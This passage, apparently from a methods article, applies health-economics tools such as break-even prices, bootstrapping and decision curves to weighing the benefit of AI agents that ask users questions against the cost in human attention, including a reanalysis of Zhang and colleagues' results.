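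*Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events* reports a split interval for the extra cost of a heart device per unit of health gained. In one group of patients, the interval covers everything below −$692 and everything above $34,706. When an interval splits like this, the lead in net score at each price, with its own interval, is easier to read than the ratio.

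Resampling tasks, often called bootstrapping, avoids the formula:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the 100, allowing repeats.
2. For each drawn task, take both agents' results and the human work together.
3. Calculate the break-even price.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the answers.

The second step is the one people get wrong. *Methods for analyzing cost effectiveness data from cluster randomized trials* requires drawing each cost together with its outcome, because hard cases may be both expensive and unsuccessful. Zhang and colleagues follow the same principle, drawing 10,000 samples of tasks and keeping every model, cap and repeated run of a drawn task together. Treating three runs of one task as three independent tasks would make the interval too narrow.

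The experimenter also should not discard draws in which asking brings no gain. Zhang and colleagues at first excluded such draws when they estimated what share of the gain from asking remains under a cap. After seeing the airline results, they switched to Fieller intervals that keep those draws.

### Net score over a range of prices

An experimenter can plot both agents' net scores against the price, so readers can see the result at the price they think is right. In the 100-task example, which counts both questions and approvals, the autonomous agent scores 0.60 at every price. The last column gives the approximate share of resamples in which the gated agent would win, assuming the two sets of runs are independent.

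| Price per request | Gated net score | Gated lead | Resamples won by gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 89% |
| 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 68% |
| 0.04 | 0.58 | −0.02 | 38% |
| 0.05 | 0.53 | −0.07 | 14% |
| 0.08 | 0.38 | −0.22 | Under 1% |

Health economists call a plot of the last column a cost-effectiveness acceptability curve. *Economic evaluation of the NET intervention versus guideline dissemination* uses one for a programme to improve the treatment of mild head injuries in emergency departments. The curve shows how often the programme would be worth its cost at each amount a funder might pay for a given benefit.

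Medicine has a closely related method for deciding whether a test is worth using. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on how to put intervals around its results, dates the method to 2006. It starts from the *threshold probability* p, the lowest chance of disease at which a doctor or patient would choose to intervene. Someone who wants a biopsy at a 10% chance of cancer accepts nine needless biopsies to find one cancer. That choice sets the exchange rate between the two kinds of error:

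**net benefit = true positives / n − false positives / n × p / (1 − p)**

In an invented example, 12 of 100 men have cancer, and a blood test is positive for 30 of the 100, including 10 of the 12 with cancer.

| Threshold | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy if test positive | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.022 | 0.078 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.467 | −0.033 | 0 |

A test for cancer is useful only to people whose choice about a biopsy depends on the result. Anyone terrified of missing a cancer should have the biopsy regardless, and anyone who dreads biopsies should skip both. Agent experiments have the same two extremes, gating every decision and gating none. A selective gate ought to beat both across the range of prices that real users would put on being asked.

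Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) argue in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that much of the confusion about these plots would go away if the axes were labelled "benefit" and "preference". The labels also suit agent experiments, because the price reflects the user's preference, and crossing curves don't indicate a defect in either agent.

### Price against error cost

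A single curve varies the charge λ but holds the loss from an error fixed. When approvals exist to stop harmful actions, the experimenter should vary both. If the gate in the 100-task example prevents ten harmful purchases, as in the earlier discussion of approvals, and E is the loss from a harmful purchase on top of the loss from an unfinished task, then the gated agent's lead is 0.18 − 5λ + 0.10E, with no separate charge for repair.

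| Price per request | E = 0 | E = 1 | E = 2 | E = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 0.10 | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.12 | 0.18 |

The line λ = 0.036 + 0.02E separates the two verdicts, where λ is the price and E is how much worse a harmful purchase is than an unfinished one, measured in tasks. At a price of 0.05, gating wins if E is above 0.7, and at 0.10 it wins if E is above 3.2. A shopper who disagrees with the experimenter about both values can use her own to see which verdict applies.

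The number of harmful actions prevented also has an uncertainty interval, which can be wide because such actions are rare. If the gate actually prevented five rather than ten, the border would rise half as fast.

### Repeating the analysis under other choices

The price is only one of the experimenter's choices. In what psychologists call a *multiverse analysis*, researchers repeat an analysis under every defensible combination of choices and report all the results, so that they can't quietly pick the most flattering one. For the 100-task example, the choices might be how to count approvals, whether to charge for repair, and whether to charge for waiting. The table assumes four hours of waiting per task at 0.01 per hour, which reduces the gain by 0.04.

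| Counting rule | No repair or delay charge | Repair cost of 1 | Delay charge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| An approval counts as half a question | 0.051 | 0.103 | 0.04 | 0.091 |
| An approval counts as one question | 0.036 | 0.072 | 0.028 | 0.064 |

The twelve break-even prices run from 0.028 to 0.18. The gated agent wins in all twelve cases at a price of 0.02, in nine at 0.05 and in none at 0.20. Winning nine of the twelve cases doesn't mean there is a 75% chance that gating is better, because the cases aren't equally plausible and the experimenter decided how many of each to include. The table is more useful for finding which choices affect the result most. Charging fully for repair doubles the break-even price when there is no charge for delay, so the experimenter would probably learn more from timing a few repairs than from refining the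 delay charge.

These twelve cases need only stored results, as long as every request is blocking. Changing the simulated user requires new runs.

### The price in *Ask Less, Ask Better*

Zhang and colleagues follow much of this procedure. For the eight models in customer service, they compare a cap of three questions with no cap and calculate a break-even price of 0.018 per unit of attention cost, with an interval from 0.012 to 0.024. Attention cost is the number of questions plus surcharges for poor ones. A user who values her attention above the break-even price should prefer the cap.

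When Zhang and colleagues need a single price, they use 0.03, which is above the whole interval, so the cap wins. The cap lowers the task score by 2.8 points but saves 1.58 units of attention cost, worth 4.7 points at that price. At 0.01, the same saving is worth only 1.6 points, and unlimited asking wins. They disclose that they chose 0.03 as an illustration after the evaluation. They also note that the average benefit of asking roughly equals its cost at 0.03, but this is a fact about the agents and doesn't measure how much users value their attention.

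They also report that their surcharge weights have little effect on the main savings, and their re-scoring supports this. The table shows how the saving from a cap of three changes with the counting rule. It also gives break-even prices calculated from the published averages. The row for double weights is extrapolated from the same averages.

| What counts as human work | Saved by a cap of three | Break-even price per unit |
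|---|---|---|
| Messages, no surcharges | 33% | 0.030 |
| Messages plus surcharges, as published | 36% | 0.018 |
| Messages plus doubled surcharges | 37% | 0.013 |
| Separate questions, no surcharges | 32% | 0.016 |
| Published cost plus one unit per exempt request | 17% | 0.021 |

The percentage saved barely changes across the first three rows, but the break-even price falls by more than half. At 0.03 per unit, the cap wins clearly under the published weights and ties under a plain message count. The claim therefore holds for the percentage saved but not for the verdict at a fixed price.

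The last row has the opposite pattern. Charging for exempt requests halves the percentage saved but barely changes the break-even price. The effect is even clearer for the review that checks each question against earlier answers. Charging for exempt requests cuts its saving over a plain cap from 12.7% to 4.5%, but its break-even price stays at about 0.032 because agents make 3.67 exempt requests per task with or without the review.

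Weights can matter more when comparing models. Zhang and colleagues compared models in pairs under nine methods and found that dropping the surcharges left the order of costs unchanged in 237 of 252 comparisons. Eleven of the 15 reversals were between an OpenAI model and another company's, and in eight of those the OpenAI model asked more questions but had the lower cost. Because the judge slightly preferred the readability of OpenAI models' questions, Zhang and colleagues advise against treating these orders as established.

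### Which models should ask nothing

The average also combines two very different groups of models. The table gives the points gained over asking nothing for each unit of attention cost. Dividing a figure by 100 gives the break-even price against an agent that asks nothing. The column for a cap of one comes from the rounded scores in the paper's appendix.

| Model | No cap | Cap of three | Cap of one |
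|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.8 | 8.9 | 11.7 |
| Grok-4.6 | 7.3 | 9.2 | 14.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

At a price of 0.03, or 3 points per unit, the bottom four models do better with no questions than with unlimited questions. GPT-4.1, for example, scores 38.0 with no questions. With unlimited questions it scores 48.9 but uses 6.72 units, so its net score is 48.9 − 20.2 = 28.7. GPT-5.4 does equally well either way. At 0.04, only GPT-6 Astra and Grok-4.6 still do better with unlimited questions.

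At a charge of 0.08, no model does better with unlimited questions than with none. GPT-6 Astra's net score is 74.4 − 23.6 = 50.8, slightly below the 51.5 it gets without questions. But a cap of three questions raises its net score to 53.8, and Grok-4.6 also does better with a cap than without questions. Someone who tested only unlimited questions at this charge would wrongly conclude that neither model should consult the user.

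Zhang and colleagues publish a table of the best cap for each model at several prices, but they leave out the option of asking nothing. At a price of 0.03, they list a cap of one as best for five models. For four of these, the bottom four in the table above, asking nothing has a higher net score than any of the caps. The margin is about half a point for the two Llama models, which is well within the noise, and larger for GPT-4.1 and Grok-4.3. A price curve for a gated agent should always include the autonomous agent, just as a decision curve includes the option of treating nobody.

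### Other tasks and other users

The verdict on caps doesn't hold for a different kind of task. Zhang and colleagues also tested five models on interactive research, in which an agent searches a collection of documents for the answer to a question whose details the user only partly remembers. The user holds between 2 and 20 further clues and reveals one each time the agent makes a general request for help. Averaged over caps of one to eight, capping reduced the attention cost by 15.6% and lost 3.1 points out of 100. At a price of 0.03, neither the caps nor the added review improved the net score over unlimited asking.

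The saving is about 0.45 units, so the break-even price is roughly 3.1 / 0.45, or 7 points (0.07) per unit. This is about four times the figure for a cap of three in customer service, though the ratio is only rough because the two averages cover different caps and models. For a user whose price is 0.03, a cap is worthwhile on a support agent but not on a research agent.

The simulated user's manner has an effect of similar size. In the main experiments, the user gives only the facts the agent explicitly requests. Zhang and colleagues reran part of the customer-support test with the benchmark's original instructions, which make users more forthcoming, though they still reveal details gradually. With no cap, GPT-6 Astra's attention cost fell by almost half. The break-even prices below compare a cap of one with no cap and are calculated from the published averages.

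| Model | Reserved user | Original user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.106 | 0.038 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.018 | 0.015 |

At a price of 0.05, GPT-6 Astra does better with unlimited questions when the simulated user is the reserved one, and with a cap of one question when it is the original one. For GPT-4.1, the user hardly matters. Adding the review to GPT-6 Astra under a cap of one raised its score by 11.7 points with the reserved user and lowered it by 2.5 with the original user. These figures are uncertain because the test had only 60 tasks. Nobody knows which user is more realistic, so Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that experimenters should vary how forthcoming the simulated user is.

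They also state that, with the original user, caps earn a higher utility than unlimited asking. That claim uses a price of 0.2686, about nine times their usual 0.03. At 0.03, GPT-6 Astra does slightly better without a cap (83.3 points, against 82.7 with a cap of one), although GPT-4.1 still benefits from a cap.

The figure of 0.2686 is the average of the seven prices 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Net score is linear in the price, so averaging it over several prices gives exactly the net score at the average price. The two highest prices here make up 80% of the total, so they largely determine that average. An experimenter who has calculated a price curve should show the curve rather than its average.

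### How wide the range should be

A high enough price always favours the agent that uses less human work, so the verdict always reverses somewhere in a wide enough range of prices. Finding a reversal therefore doesn't show that a result is fragile.

What matters is whether the reversal falls among prices that people actually hold, and the experimenter has to establish those prices independently of the result. There are three reasonable sources:

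- measured time, including the time a person needs to return to what she was doing
- pay, or another estimate of what that time is worth, set against the value of the task
- stated preferences, from offering users the kind of choice between two agents described earlier

Suppose timing real users shows that a request in the 100-task example takes between 20 and 75 seconds in total. With the earlier values of $50 for the task and $1 a minute, the price is between about 0.007 and 0.025. This range is below the break-even price of 0.036, so gating wins at every price in it on the estimated scores, and the only remaining doubt comes from sampling error. If requests instead take from 30 seconds to five minutes, the range is 0.01 to 0.10, which includes the break-even price, so the answer depends on the user.

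*A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* chooses its range well. It plots thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 but specifies in advance that only those from 0.05 to 0.30 will be used for interpretation. A missed cancer counts about 19 times as much as a needless referral at 0.05, and about 2.3 times as much at 0.30. Readers can see the results at extreme values, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

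A range of prices can also be too narrow. The content-moderation study by Bachar and colleagues, for example, did not test cases where an error costs far more than a review. An experimenter who picks the range after seeing the curves can make almost any result look robust or fragile.

Price uncertainty and sampling error need separate treatment because adding more tasks reduces only sampling error. The trial protocol *The effect of telephone-based interpersonal psychotherapy for the treatment of postpartum depression* varies chosen inputs, such as the prices attached to services, in a sensitivity analysis and uses resampling for the measured costs and effects. It also sets the range of values for one recovery, from $0 to $300,000, before the trial has any results.

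### Reporting checklist

- Give task success and each kind of human work separately for both configurations.
- State what counts as one unit of work and which requests are exempt.
- Say whether the agents knew the price or were tuned to it, and re-run them at other prices if so.
- Report the break-even price with an interval that keeps each task's results together.
- Translate that price into minutes for a task of stated value.
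- Plot net score over a price range chosen in advance from time, pay or preferences, and include the agent that asks nothing.
- Map price against error cost if the gate is there to stop harmful actions.
- Repeat the comparison with other counting rules, reply delays and simulated users, and report every result.
- Publish the logs, with the text, type and time of every request.
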